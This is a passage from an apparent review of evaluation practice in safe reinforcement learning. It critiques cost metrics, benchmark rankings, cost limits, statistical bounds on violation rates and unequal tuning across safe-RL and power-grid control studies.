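The table defines the usual summaries for a test of $N$ episodes. Episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and has a return of $R_i$ and a total safety cost of $C_i$. It violates a limit in $V_i$ steps, and its longest run of consecutive violations lasts $L_i$ steps.

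| Summary | Formula | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i$ | Violations that the reward doesn't penalise |
| Mean episode cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | Differences between good and bad days |
| Violation rate per step | $\sum_i V_i \big/ \sum_i T_i$ | Size of each violation |
| Cost rate in training | Total cost divided by total steps, over all of training | Safety of the final policy |
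| Tail average | Mean of $C_i$ over the worst share $q$ of episodes | Everything outside the tail |
| Safety probability | Share of episodes with $C_i=0$ | Severity of the unsafe episodes |
| Longest run | $L_i/T_i$ | Size of the violations, and all shorter runs |

Suppose controllers P and Q each run for 100 test days of 96 steps, with a cost of 1 for each step in violation. P violates the limit for one step every day. Q has 98 clean days and two days with 50 consecutive violations each. Both have a mean cost of 1 per day and a violation rate of about 1%. Q has the better safety probability, at 0.98 compared with 0, but P has the better tail average, with a mean cost of 1 over its worst tenth of days compared with 10 for Q. P is safer if the limit protects a power line from overheating, since the line can cool after each quarter-hour violation, while Q overloads it for 12.5 hours at a time.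 But Q is safer if a single violation trips a breaker and blacks out a hospital.

Safety probability also depends on episode length. A controller with an independent 0.1% chance of a violation at each step gets through a 96-step day safely 91% of the time, but a month of 8,064 five-minute steps only 0.03% of the time. Safety probabilities from benchmarks with different episode lengths are therefore not comparable.

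A tail average needs many test episodes, because the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode. It can still be informative alongside the mean. Eckel and colleagues tested CPO on a goal-reaching task and found a mean cost of 42.6 and an average of 85.2 over the worst half of episodes. The second number is exactly twice the first, so the better half of episodes had no cost.

Some researchers look at the worst case instead. OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares methods by their largest violation during training and by how often their episodes stay under the cost limit. It finds that PPO with a Lagrangian has larger extremes than the version with a PID controller. However, its plots omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may remove the rare, severe episodes that a measure of extremes should capture.

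### Runs of consecutive violations

Eckel and colleagues developed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to measure how long violations last during training. Let $D$ be the batch of episodes that a learner collects between two updates of its policy. The metric keeps the largest value of $L_i/T_i$ in each batch and averages over batches:

$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{i\in D}\frac{L_i}{T_i}\Big]$$

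Eckel and colleagues calculate the average separately for each third of training, because most exploration happens early. They can also average only the worst batches, and in their Safety-Gymnasium results they use the worst tenth.

Circle2D is a small task in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. On its hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits a tail average of the cost, had the same cost rate of 0.11 in training. But WCSAC's violations lasted much longer in the last third of training, when its EMCC, which reflects the length of violations, was 0.50 and CPO's was 0.20. The ranking reverses for the final policies, where CPO had a mean cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, and WCSAC had a mean cost of 0.01.

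A low EMCC can also mean that a learner has settled on an unsafe policy. The Lagrangian version of TRPO scored 0.19 on the same level because it took the shortest route, straight through the forbidden area. Its final cost was 9.

Dividing by episode length helps when episodes end early. In the hopping task, the Lagrangian version of TRPO had lower episode costs early in training than SAC-LB, which adds a barrier function to SAC. But its episodes were much shorter, and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76. On a power grid, the same division can understate a danger. An hour-long overload scores 0.04 in a one-day episode of five-minute steps and 0.0015 in a four-week episode, although the line heats up equally in both. Reporting the longest run in minutes would avoid this problem.

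Batch size is a more serious problem for rankings. In these experiments, CPO and TRPO collected ten or twenty episodes per batch, while the SAC methods collected one. Suppose one episode in a hundred contains a run of violations that lasts half the episode. Averaged over the worst tenth of batches, EMCC is 0.05 for a learner with one episode per batch and about 0.48 for an equally safe learner with ten. This bias works against CPO, so the comparison with WCSAC still holds, but many other differences between the two groups are hard to interpret.

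### Counting wins under the cost limit

Like Ray and colleagues, *CRAX* ranks every safe method above every unsafe one, counting a method as safe if its cost is below 25. In each of 24 comparisons, covering eight robot tasks at three difficulty levels, the safe method with the highest return wins. Each method trains for 500 million steps with ten seeds.

The entrants include three methods that handle constraints without a standard Lagrangian. P3O adds a penalty to PPO that grows while the cost exceeds the limit. FOCOPS restricts each update to small policy changes that should keep the cost within the limit. CRPO steps towards higher reward when the estimated cost is acceptable and towards lower cost otherwise.

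| Method | Wins | Comparisons in which it was safe |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 |
| PPO without constraints | 2 | 3 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled Lagrangian | 1 | 19 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 1 | 12 |
| Sauté PPO | 1 | 6 |

P3O has the most wins, but it exceeded the limit in seven comparisons. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it only once, but had lower returns. Counting wins scores an unsafe result the same as a safe second place, so it favours methods that often do very well over methods that rarely fail. Someone who needs a single method for an unfamiliar task might prefer PPO-Lagrangian.

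Unconstrained PPO also won twice, which was possible only because its cost stayed under the limit of 25 on those tasks, even though its training did not penalize cost. On two of the easiest tasks, no method exceeded the limit even during training, so differences between methods there reflect reward alone.

The choice of limit matters too. When *CRAX* retrained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35, the stricter limit reduced its return by much more than the looser one increased it. Tuning can have a larger effect. On the block-pushing task, reducing one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of P3O and both Lagrangian versions from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

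The count of wins uses only the final policy. To compare behaviour during training, *CRAX* also calculates a cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(t_1-t_0)}\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the episode cost after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the cost limit, and training runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$. A value of 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average. Unlike the cost rate, this measure does not improve when a learner lowers a cost that is already within the limit.

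P3O has the most wins, but its high cumulative violation makes it a poor choice for training on real equipment. Of the four methods with published values, it had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one at the easiest level. It also learned fastest, with a reward efficiency (the average return over training divided by the best final return of any constrained method) of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian.

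### Reporting safety probability beside return

Because Wagner and colleagues aim for zero violations, they report safety probability together with a measure they call safe reward, which sets the return of every unsafe episode to zero before averaging:

$$R_{\text{safe}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i\,\mathbb{1}(C_i=0)$$

The table gives some of the paper's results for a task in which a robot must reach goals among hazards. SB-TRPO is the paper's own method, and all the other methods had a cost limit of zero.

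| Method | Return | Cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 | −2.2 |

On the raw scores, CUP comes first on return, FOCOPS on safe reward and C-TRPO on safety probability. Wagner and colleagues add two conditions when they pick the best value in each column. A method can lead on safe reward only if at least half its episodes are safe, and on safety probability only if its safe reward is positive. With these conditions, SB-TRPO leads on safe reward and TRPO-Lagrangian on safety probability. The conditions are sensible, but a small difference can decide whether a method qualifies. RCPO had a safety probability of 0.85 but was ineligible to lead on that measure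 because its safe reward was −0.012.

Safe reward also gives misleading scores when returns are negative. CPO's mean return was −1.5 but its safe reward was −1.3, because replacing an unsafe episode's negative return with zero raises the average. On most grid tasks, the reward is the negative of an operating cost, so a controller that broke a limit in every episode would have a safe reward of zero, higher than any safe controller's. Giving unsafe episodes a fixed return below that of the worst safe episode would correct this.

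### Pareto fronts and weighted sums

A method is Pareto-efficient if no other method has both a higher return and a lower safety cost. Suppose method X has a return of 100 and a cost of 20, Y has 80 and 5, and Z has 0 and 25. X and Y are Pareto-efficient, but Z isn't, because X and Y both have higher returns and lower costs. The comparison doesn't require weights, a common unit or a cost limit. Because there is no cost limit, the method with the highest return is always Pareto-efficient, however unsafe it is.

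A Pareto comparison usually represents each method by a single point, although most methods have a setting that trades safety for reward. When Wagner and colleagues varied this setting in SB-TRPO, the resulting policies lay along an almost straight line from higher reward to higher safety probability. Comparing such lines is fairer than comparing single points, because a method may look inefficient at one setting and efficient at another.

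To choose between X and Y, researchers can combine the two measures into a weighted sum:

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde{R}-(1-\alpha)\tilde{C}$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only cost matters, to 1, where only return matters. Because return and cost have different units, the formula uses scaled values $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{C}$. Min-max scaling sets the lowest value among the methods being compared to 0 and the highest to 1. The scores below use $\alpha=0.5$, first for X, Y and Z alone and then with a fourth method, W, added.

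| Method | Return | Cost | Score without W | Score with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 20 | 0.125 | 0.485 |
| Y | 80 | 5 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Z | 0 | 25 | −0.500 | −0.020 |
| W | 50 | 500 | not entered | −0.250 |

Adding W to the comparison moves X ahead of Y, although the returns and costs of X and Y are unchanged and W is worse than both on both measures. X has 20 more units of return than Y and 15 more units of cost. Without W, costs range from 5 to 25 and one unit of cost offsets 5 units of return, so X's extra cost is equivalent to 75 units of return and Y ranks higher. W widens the cost range to 5 to 500, so one unit of cost offsets only 0.2 units of return and X's extra cost is equivalent to about 3.

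### SafeOR-Gym's tasks

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods with a Pareto front followed by a weighted sum. Its nine environments come from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Three concern power systems: unit commitment, grid storage, and building new generators and lines. The others cover two forms of factory scheduling, blending, inventory, compressor maintenance and air separation.

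The basic unit commitment task has five generators, 24 hourly steps and no network. If the policy's action would violate a generator's minimum running time or change its output too quickly, the environment corrects the action and records a safety cost.

The storage task has three buses, each with a generator and a battery, and one of the three lines is out of service because of wildfire risk. The environment trims requests that exceed a device's limits and adds the excess to the safety cost, so trimming doesn't hide unsafe requests. In both tasks, failing to meet demand lowers the reward but isn't a safety violation in itself, so a controller could cut off customers and still have a safety cost of zero.

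Most of the cases are deterministic, so Ramanujam and colleagues can use a conventional solver to calculate the highest reward possible without breaking any constraint. Few grid benchmarks offer this reference point. In unit commitment, the cheapest safe schedule costs 197,258, and FOCOPS had no violations at a cost of 220,312, about 12% more. In the inventory task, the best learner reached 67% of the optimum, while a simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock runs low reached 97%. A ranking of the learners alone would not show that they all did worse than this rule.

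### How SafeOR-Gym ranks eight methods

The main comparison covers eight cases from seven of the environments, because the maintenance task appears both with and without random machine failures. Ramanujam and colleagues first find the Pareto-efficient methods in each case. They then calculate $S_\alpha$ for 101 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 and count the method that leads at the most weights as the best performer.

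They also count how often each method is feasible, meaning its cost is at most 25, and how often it is "reasonably optimal", meaning it is feasible and its reward is within 35% of the solver's. All four counts are out of eight cases.

| Method | Feasible | Reasonably optimal | Pareto-efficient | Best performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
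| CRPO | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| SAC with a PID controller | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian performs best overall. It was Pareto-efficient in seven cases but feasible in only five, and it was both in only four. In the other three Pareto-efficient cases, blending and the two factory scheduling cases, it was infeasible, with costs of 190, 71 and 71.

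The count of seven also seems to be one too high. In grid storage, SAC-Lagrangian has a higher published average reward than TRPO-Lagrangian (−68,691 vs. −90,266) and a lower average cost (0.03 vs. 0.05), so TRPO-Lagrangian isn't Pareto-efficient there.

The next table compares the best performers with the methods that would win under the *CRAX* rule, which picks the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25.

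| Case | Best performer in SafeOR-Gym | Its cost | Highest reward under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | CRPO | 0 | CRPO |
| Maintenance | SAC-Lagrangian and SAC with PID | 11,461 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Maintenance with random failures | TRPO-Lagrangian | 21 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Unit commitment | FOCOPS | 0 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Grid storage | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.03 | SAC-Lagrangian |
| Blending | FOCOPS | 180 | None |
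| Factory scheduling | TRPO-Lagrangian | 71 | None |
| Factory scheduling with assigned equipment | TRPO-Lagrangian | 71 | None |

TRPO-Lagrangian wins three cases under each rule, but only one of those cases is the same under both. Half of the best performers exceed the cost limit. In the last three cases, no method meets the limit, but one still ranks first by weighted sum.

The maintenance result is the most misleading because the two SAC methods had the highest reward but a safety cost more than 450 times the limit. Their reward was highest because it subtracts only the cost of producing and buying gas, so a plant that supplies too little saves money. The shortage counts towards the safety cost, and Ramanujam and colleagues report that SAC-Lagrangian had the highest rates of unmet demand and maintenance failures. Only TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit.

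The formula for $S_\alpha$ doesn't include the cost limit, which explains the difference in unit commitment. TRPO-Lagrangian's schedule was 0.9% cheaper than FOCOPS's, and its safety cost of 9.2 was within the limit. The weighted sum still penalizes this safety cost, so FOCOPS leads at 92 of the 101 weights.

In blending, FOCOPS wins under 51 weights and SAC-Lagrangian under 50. Yet FOCOPS earned a reward of only 0.01, meaning its plant sold almost nothing, and its constraint cost was still seven times the limit.

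Adding a network to unit commitment changes the ranking again. In Ramanujam and colleagues' version with four buses and five lines, CRPO was the only Pareto-efficient method and had no violations. TRPO-Lagrangian's schedule was 76% more expensive and had a safety cost of 4.2. This result is more relevant to power grids than the single-bus result that counts towards the main totals.

### When other entrants decide the winner

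Ramanujam and colleagues scale reward and cost to between 0 and 1 within each environment. They warn that this can shrink large differences in violations and favour methods with high rewards. The results for maintenance with random failures show that the scale covers all eight methods, including those that aren't Pareto-efficient. TRPO-Lagrangian wins that case, but SAC-Lagrangian would win if the scale covered only the efficient methods.

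The scaling example therefore applies to SafeOR-Gym, where DDPG-Lagrangian has both the lowest reward (−1,701) and the highest cost (11,676) and so sets one end of each scale. With DDPG-Lagrangian included, TRPO-Lagrangian leads at 53 weights, SAC-Lagrangian at 41 and CPO at 7. Removing it would put SAC-Lagrangian, which has a cost of 11,521, in first place with 50 weights to TRPO-Lagrangian's 46, although no other result had changed.

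Choosing the method that leads at the most weights also causes a problem similar to vote splitting in an election. In maintenance without random failures, the two SAC methods lead at 40 weights, TRPO-Lagrangian at 36 and FOCOPS at 25. The two SAC methods win because TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS split the weights that put more emphasis on safety. Without FOCOPS, TRPO-Lagrangian would lead at 52 weights and win. FOCOPS doesn't set either end of the scales here, so better scaling alone would not remove this effect.

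Some Pareto-efficient methods cannot rank first at any weight. With random failures, this is true of P3O and SAC with a PID controller. It happens when a method lies between two others but performs worse than a mixture of them would.

Fixed reference points would make each score independent of the other algorithms being compared. SafeOR-Gym could measure reward against its solver's optimum and cost against its limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian's cost would then be 461 times the limit regardless of which other algorithms were tested. Fixed thresholds still create arbitrary boundaries. In the inventory task, CRPO's reward was 32.6% below the optimum and CPO's was 35.2% below, but only CRPO counts as reasonably optimal. In the maintenance task, CRPO just misses feasibility with a cost of 25.56. Publishing the raw rewards and costs lets readers see how close these cases were.

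### Gaps between training and evaluation

All these rankings use results from ten evaluation episodes after training. Ramanujam and colleagues also compare the evaluation results with those from the last stage of training. They call a gap significant if it is more than 100 and also more than 30%.

In grid storage, SAC-Lagrangian's evaluation cost was 0.03, but its gap was significant, so its average cost at the end of training must have been above 100. The best performer was therefore far over the limit at the end of training but almost perfectly safe in evaluation. P3O has the same discrepancy in the inventory task, where its evaluation cost was zero.

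One possible cause is exploration, because researchers often turn off the randomness in a learner's actions during evaluation. A policy that is safe only without this randomness may be operating very close to a limit.

Ramanujam and colleagues offer a different explanation for the SAC and DDPG methods, which is that they reuse old data from a replay buffer, so their cost estimates may not match the current policy's behaviour. This can't explain every gap, because P3O and FOCOPS don't use a replay buffer and still had significant cost gaps in blending and both maintenance cases.

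TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CRPO had no significant gaps in the eight main cases, which makes their results there more credible. But all three had significant cost gaps in the air separation task, where every method's evaluation cost was above 11,000.

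## Why published comparisons often do not line up

Rankings like these compare methods within one study. Readers also compare scores between studies, which is valid only if the studies ran the same test. Even studies that used the same simulator often ran different tests.

### Five studies on one simulator

RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR both run on Grid2Op, and so do three other recent studies. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search. When a line nears its limit, the search simulates sequences of topology changes and favours the one that keeps the grid running longest. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Gitesh Malik) adds a safety filter that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If a line would exceed 98% of its thermal limit, the filter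 replaces the action with doing nothing. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model during training to propose alternatives to a learner's worst past actions. These alternatives are run in the simulator, and the learner trains on the results along with its own experience.

| | RL2Grid | MARL2Grid-TR | Zetto and colleagues | Malik | Zhang and colleagues |
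|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substations | 14, 36, 118 | 14, 118 | 14 | 14 and a larger grid | 36, 118 |
| Longest episode | About a month | 28 days; 7 days on the large grid | 28 days | 200 steps (under 17 hours) | 3 or 7 days |
| Actions | 50 preselected topology changes | 61, 55 and 89 for three controllers (14 substations) | 203 topology actions | Do nothing or disconnect one line | About 60,000 or 70,000 topology changes |
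| Built-in rules | Optional idling or recovery | Optional idling | Search starts at 98% loading | Filter, in some versions | None after training |
| Safety measures besides survival | Blackout events, overloads | Blackout events, overloads | None | Peak loading, filter interventions | Overload and voltage violation rates |
| Reference without learning | None | Doing nothing | Doing nothing | Random actions with the filter | None in the main tables |
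| Training runs per method | 5 | 5 | 4 for the three best methods | Not given | Not given |

The closest match is between MARL2Grid-TR and the study by Zetto and colleagues. Both use 8,064-step episodes for topology control on the 14-substation grid, and their action lists also seem to agree. MARL2Grid-TR's three lists total 205 entries. If every list includes one do-nothing entry, both studies have 202 switching actions. A single PPO controller survived 0.38 of an episode in MARL2Grid-TR and 0.40 in the other study.

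The two environments still differ, perhaps in their demand data, outages or thermal limits. A controller that does nothing survived 0.18 of an episode in MARL2Grid-TR but only 0.105, or 847 steps, in the AlphaZero study. Tuning and training can't explain this gap, because such a controller involves neither. PPO lasted 2.1 times as long as the do-nothing controller in MARL2Grid-TR and 3.8 times as long in the AlphaZero study, so the similar PPO scores may be a coincidence.

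The top scores are even harder to compare. Zetto and colleagues report 0.98 for their best controller, against 0.79 for MAPPO in MARL2Grid-TR. The MAPPO score comes from a test after training, but the 0.98 is the average of each run's peak score during training, which is partly luck because each peak is the best of many evaluations.

Malik's scores aren't comparable with any of these. His episodes end after 200 steps, but doing nothing kept the 14-substation grid running for more than four times that long on average. His plain PPO controller lasted only 164 steps on that grid under normal conditions. It could only do nothing or disconnect a line, and disconnecting a line usually pushes more power onto the others. The filter may help partly by making the controller act less often, and a do-nothing baseline would show how much of the benefit comes from that.

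All four versions of the controller survived all 200 steps on the larger grid, so survival could not distinguish them. Average peak loading was 0.88 for plain PPO and 0.87 for the full system. The evidence for Malik's conclusion that plain RL is insufficient comes from the small grid with a forced line outage, where plain PPO lasted 50 steps, PPO with the filter 158 and the full system 200. The size of the larger grid is also uncertain. The paper lists 118 buses and 59 lines, which are too few to connect that many buses. The 36-substation grid in the language-model study has 59 lines, so Malik probably used that grid.

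Zhang and colleagues describe test episodes of 864 steps on the 36-substation grid, yet report that their controller survived 1,028 steps on average. That score would be possible if the episodes could run for 2,016 steps, or one week, which their settings also list as a maximum. The controller would then have survived an average of 86 hours of a 168-hour week. In a separate comparison over twelve months, the same controller kept the grid running for 160 to 170 hours a week, but the daily plots for that comparison come from its "top-performing weeks".

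On the 118-substation grid, the language-model method survived 357 steps and ordinary SAC survived 92. In MARL2Grid-TR, a do-nothing policy survived 0.29 of a week, or about 585 steps, on a grid that also has 186 lines. Different data could explain the gap, but the language-model study has no do-nothing baseline, so readers cannot tell whether any of its five methods did better than doing nothing.

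Safety rankings can also depend on how a paper weights different violations. Zhang and colleagues train with a weight of 0.9 on voltage violations and 0.1 on overloads, but swap these weights when they report costs. On the 36-substation grid, a learner guided by simple physical rules had overloads in 0.45% of steps and voltage violations in 3.99%, compared with 0.82% and 1.44% for the language-model method. With the reporting weights, the rule-guided learner has a cost of 0.80 and the language-model method 0.88, which makes the rule-guided learner the safest of the five methods. With the training weights, the costs are 3.63 and 1.38, and the rule-guided learner drops to fourth. The published table lists the rule-guided learner's cost as 0.52, which neither set of weights produces.

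Few of these numbers can be compared directly. PPO's survival on the 14-substation grid is roughly comparable between MARL2Grid-TR and the AlphaZero study, if the do-nothing score is shown with it. Overload rates are comparable only within a study, because each study uses different episodes and different controllers, which survive for different lengths of time. The most reliable way to compare methods is to run them all together. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* compared the common methods this way, and Zetto and colleagues took their strongest PPO baseline from that survey.

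### How 25 became the standard cost limit

Ray and colleagues set the cost limit to 25 in their 2019 Safety Gym experiments, which allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Later studies reused this limit, sometimes with costs that were defined differently. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 25 the "native" limit of Safety-Gymnasium.

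Some studies use a different cost limit or state it in a different unit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* used 20 on Safety Gym. *Safe CoR* (2024), which combines safe RL with imitation of experts, set limits of 0.025 and 0.02. These are equivalent to 25 and 20 if they apply to the average cost per step, although they look a thousand times stricter.

| Study or suite | Limit | What the cost adds up |
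|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym experiments | 25 | Steps with unsafe contact |
| *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* | 20 | Steps with unsafe contact |
| Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe | 25 | Unsafe contact in some tasks, excessive speed in others |
| *Safe CoR* | 0.025 and 0.02 | Unsafe contact, apparently averaged per step |
| SafeOR-Gym | 25 | Corrections, excesses and shortages, depending on the task |
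| RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR, overloads | 50 | Overloaded and disconnected lines, summed over steps |

Even within one suite, the same cost limit is lenient on some tasks and severe on others. In Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium results, unconstrained PPO had 1.31 times the permitted cost when the four-legged robot pushed a box and 33 times when it ran in circles. Meeting the limit meant cutting cost by 24% in the first task and 97% in the second.

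On a task with short episodes, a borrowed limit could have no effect. If each hour with a violation added 1 to the safety cost in SafeOR-Gym's 24-hour unit commitment task, the total could reach only 24, below the borrowed limit of 25, and a controller that violated a constraint every hour would count as safe. The language-model study by Zhang and colleagues seems to have the same problem. Its estimate of long-run safety cost always lies between 0 and 1, and a penalty applies only if the estimate exceeds 1, so the penalty can never apply with the published settings. Adding this safety component to an older language-model method nevertheless raised survival on the large grid from 190 to 271 steps. The improvement must have another cause, such as the network that the two estimates share, or chance.

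The unit of the cost can also change how a method learns. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) compared seven learners in a wargame simulator. They note that the penalty weight in FOCOPS depends on the cost's unit, so they entered violation rates in percent, the range that suits the method's published settings. With the simple update $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha(J_c-d)$, expressing costs in percent instead of fractions makes each step in $\lambda$ 100 times larger. Each violation that $\lambda$ multiplies is also 100 times larger, so the effective penalty grows 10,000 times as fast, although the physical limit is the same.

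Converting a limit is no more reliable than copying it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* converts the total limit $d$ into a per-step limit of $d(1-\gamma)$, which suits a discounted total. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 25 becomes 0.25 per step, ten times the 0.025 obtained by dividing 25 by 1,000 steps. In the paper's experiments, the correspondence between the two kinds of limit holds approximately for two running robots but fails for a car that presses buttons.

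### Testing over several limits

Using the same limit for every task can also hide differences between methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested four methods on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a limit of 20. Returns ranged from 5.8 to 24.3 on the goal-reaching task, but only from 0.7 to 1.9 on the pushing task, and none exceeded 2.7 on the button task. The paper concludes that the uniform limit made the methods indistinguishable on the pushing and button tasks, and defends the usual practice of choosing a limit for each task.

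Setting a separate cost limit for each task keeps a test informative, but it also lets researchers pick limits that suit their method. Testing several limits per task prevents this and keeps the test informative. Suppose method A has a return of 20 with a limit of 10 and 22 with a limit of 25, while method B has returns of 5 and 24. A study that tests only the limit of 25 ranks B first, but an operator who can accept a cost of only 10 would do better with A.

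The limits could be fixed fractions of the unconstrained learner's cost, such as 50%, 10% and 1%, so that they require a similar reduction on every task. They should also include any limit set by physics or regulation, whatever fraction it is. Each limit needs its own training run, because a policy trained for a limit of 25 is weak evidence of how the same method would do with a limit of 5.

### How much a clean test record proves

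A policy with no violations in its test may still violate its limits in operation. Let $p$ be the probability that an episode contains a violation. The probability of $n$ independent episodes without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For more than about 30 episodes, this is close to $3/n$.

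| Episodes, all clean | Upper bound on $p$ | A study with this many test episodes per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Malik, unless otherwise stated |
| 10 | 26% | SafeOR-Gym |
| 50 | 5.8% | PowerZooJax, transmission task |
| 100 | 3.0% | Tetteh and Fleming |
| 200 | 1.5% | Bagci and colleagues, per scenario |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | None of these studies |

A controller that goes ten days without breaking a limit could still break one on a quarter of days. Lowering that bound to 1 day in 10,000 takes about 30,000 days without a violation, or 82 years of simulated operation.

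Grid benchmarks may not have that much data. Zetto and colleagues used 1,004 different months of demand and generation. Even if they had kept all of them for testing and seen no collapse, the bound on the collapse rate would be 0.3% per month. Rerunning a deterministic policy on the same month adds no information unless the outages change, because the result is the same. Neighbouring days with similar weather add less information than independent days, and so do overlapping test sets, like those drawn from 90 days in PowerZooJax.

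When a test does contain violations, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding bound. Bagci and colleagues use it to check whether a policy violates its limits in at most 5% of missions. With 200 test missions, the bound stays below 5% only if there are at most four violations. A policy with a true rate of 3% satisfies the requirement but would pass only about 28% of the time. Concluding with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 5% takes at least 16 violations, so counts from 5 to 15 are inconclusive.

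### Why pooled seeds don't certify a policy

A study with five seeds and 50 clean episodes per seed has 250 clean episodes in total. Putting 250 into the formula gives a bound of 1.2%, but each seed produces a different policy, and this bound applies to the average violation rate of the five. If four of them never violate a limit, the fifth could have a rate of five times 1.2%, or about 6%, without breaking the bound on the average. Pooling therefore gives no more assurance about the one policy that someone might install than the 5.8% bound from that policy's own 50 episodes.

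The pooled figure also does not measure how reliably the training method produces good policies. Five good policies are only five trials of the method, so by the same formula up to 45% of future training runs could fail.

Results can vary greatly between training seeds. Bagci and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of PPO with three seeds and tested each policy 200 times in every scenario. In one scenario, the recommended plan violated a limit at most 10 times with the first seed, 39 times with the second and 153 times with the third. One policy's count cannot be used to estimate another's violation rate, so the study calculates a separate bound for each policy in each scenario.

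Averaging over scenarios can also hide a high violation rate in one of them. The second policy had a violation rate of 19.5% in the difficult scenario and no violations in the other four, so its overall rate was 3.9%, within the 5% limit on the average. On a grid, the scenarios could be seasons or types of outage, and a controller could meet a yearly limit while failing most often on winter evenings.

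### Unequal tuning

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time on it. The AlphaZero study suggests how much this can matter. With its original reward, the AlphaZero controller peaked at 7,486 steps, only 83 more than the strongest PPO baseline, which reached 7,403. Zetto and colleagues then tried other rewards. The controller reached 4,484 steps with a composite of four weighted terms and 7,937 with a reward of 1 for every step survived. Results for the same algorithm thus differed by 3,453 steps depending on the reward, more than forty times the original gap between the two algorithms.

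The main comparison is between AlphaZero with the best of six rewards and PPO with its own adapted reward. The simple survival reward might have helped PPO too. A fairer test would try the same six rewards with both algorithms and choose a reward for each using data kept separate from the final test.

Two implementations of the same algorithm can also give different results. Ji and colleagues trained PPO with a Lagrangian on a goal-reaching task using two code bases. In their own code, the cost was 1.50 times the limit and the return was 0.47 times that of unconstrained PPO. In OpenAI's older code, the cost was 0.77 times the limit and the return was 0.66 times that of unconstrained PPO. Only the OpenAI version stayed within the safety limit, and it also had the higher return. A new method that beats Ji and colleagues' version might therefore still lose to OpenAI's. With only about three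 seeds, some of the difference may be chance.

In *CRAX*, changing one PPO setting more than doubled the returns of three methods on the block-pushing task. Equal treatment requires the same number of tuning trials for every method, on tasks or data that the final test doesn't use. Leaving every method at its published settings is not equal treatment if those settings were chosen for a different task.

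### Unequal training

Training budgets vary even more than settings. In Zetto and colleagues' experiments, AlphaZero needed about 40 million training steps, 400 times as many as the strongest PPO baseline. Zhang and colleagues trained for only 10,000 steps, or 35 days of grid operation, which is barely longer than one full episode in the AlphaZero study. Ordinary SAC may have scored low in their experiments mostly because it had learned so little by then.

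Methods trained for the same number of steps can still use very different amounts of computation. In the language-model study, each method had 10,000 steps, but using the language model increased training time from about 5 hours to 35. It also increased the graphics memory needed from 16 GB to about 80 GB and required extra simulations to check the model's suggestions. In 35 hours, ordinary SAC could have trained for about 70,000 steps. Equal time limits can also skew a comparison. RL2Grid's 48-hour limit cut short the training of learners with slower heuristics.

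Which of two methods performs better can change during training, as it did for MAPPO and PPO in MARL2Grid-TR. Publishing the whole learning curve against both steps and hours would let readers compare methods at the amount of training they can run.

### Unequal prior knowledge

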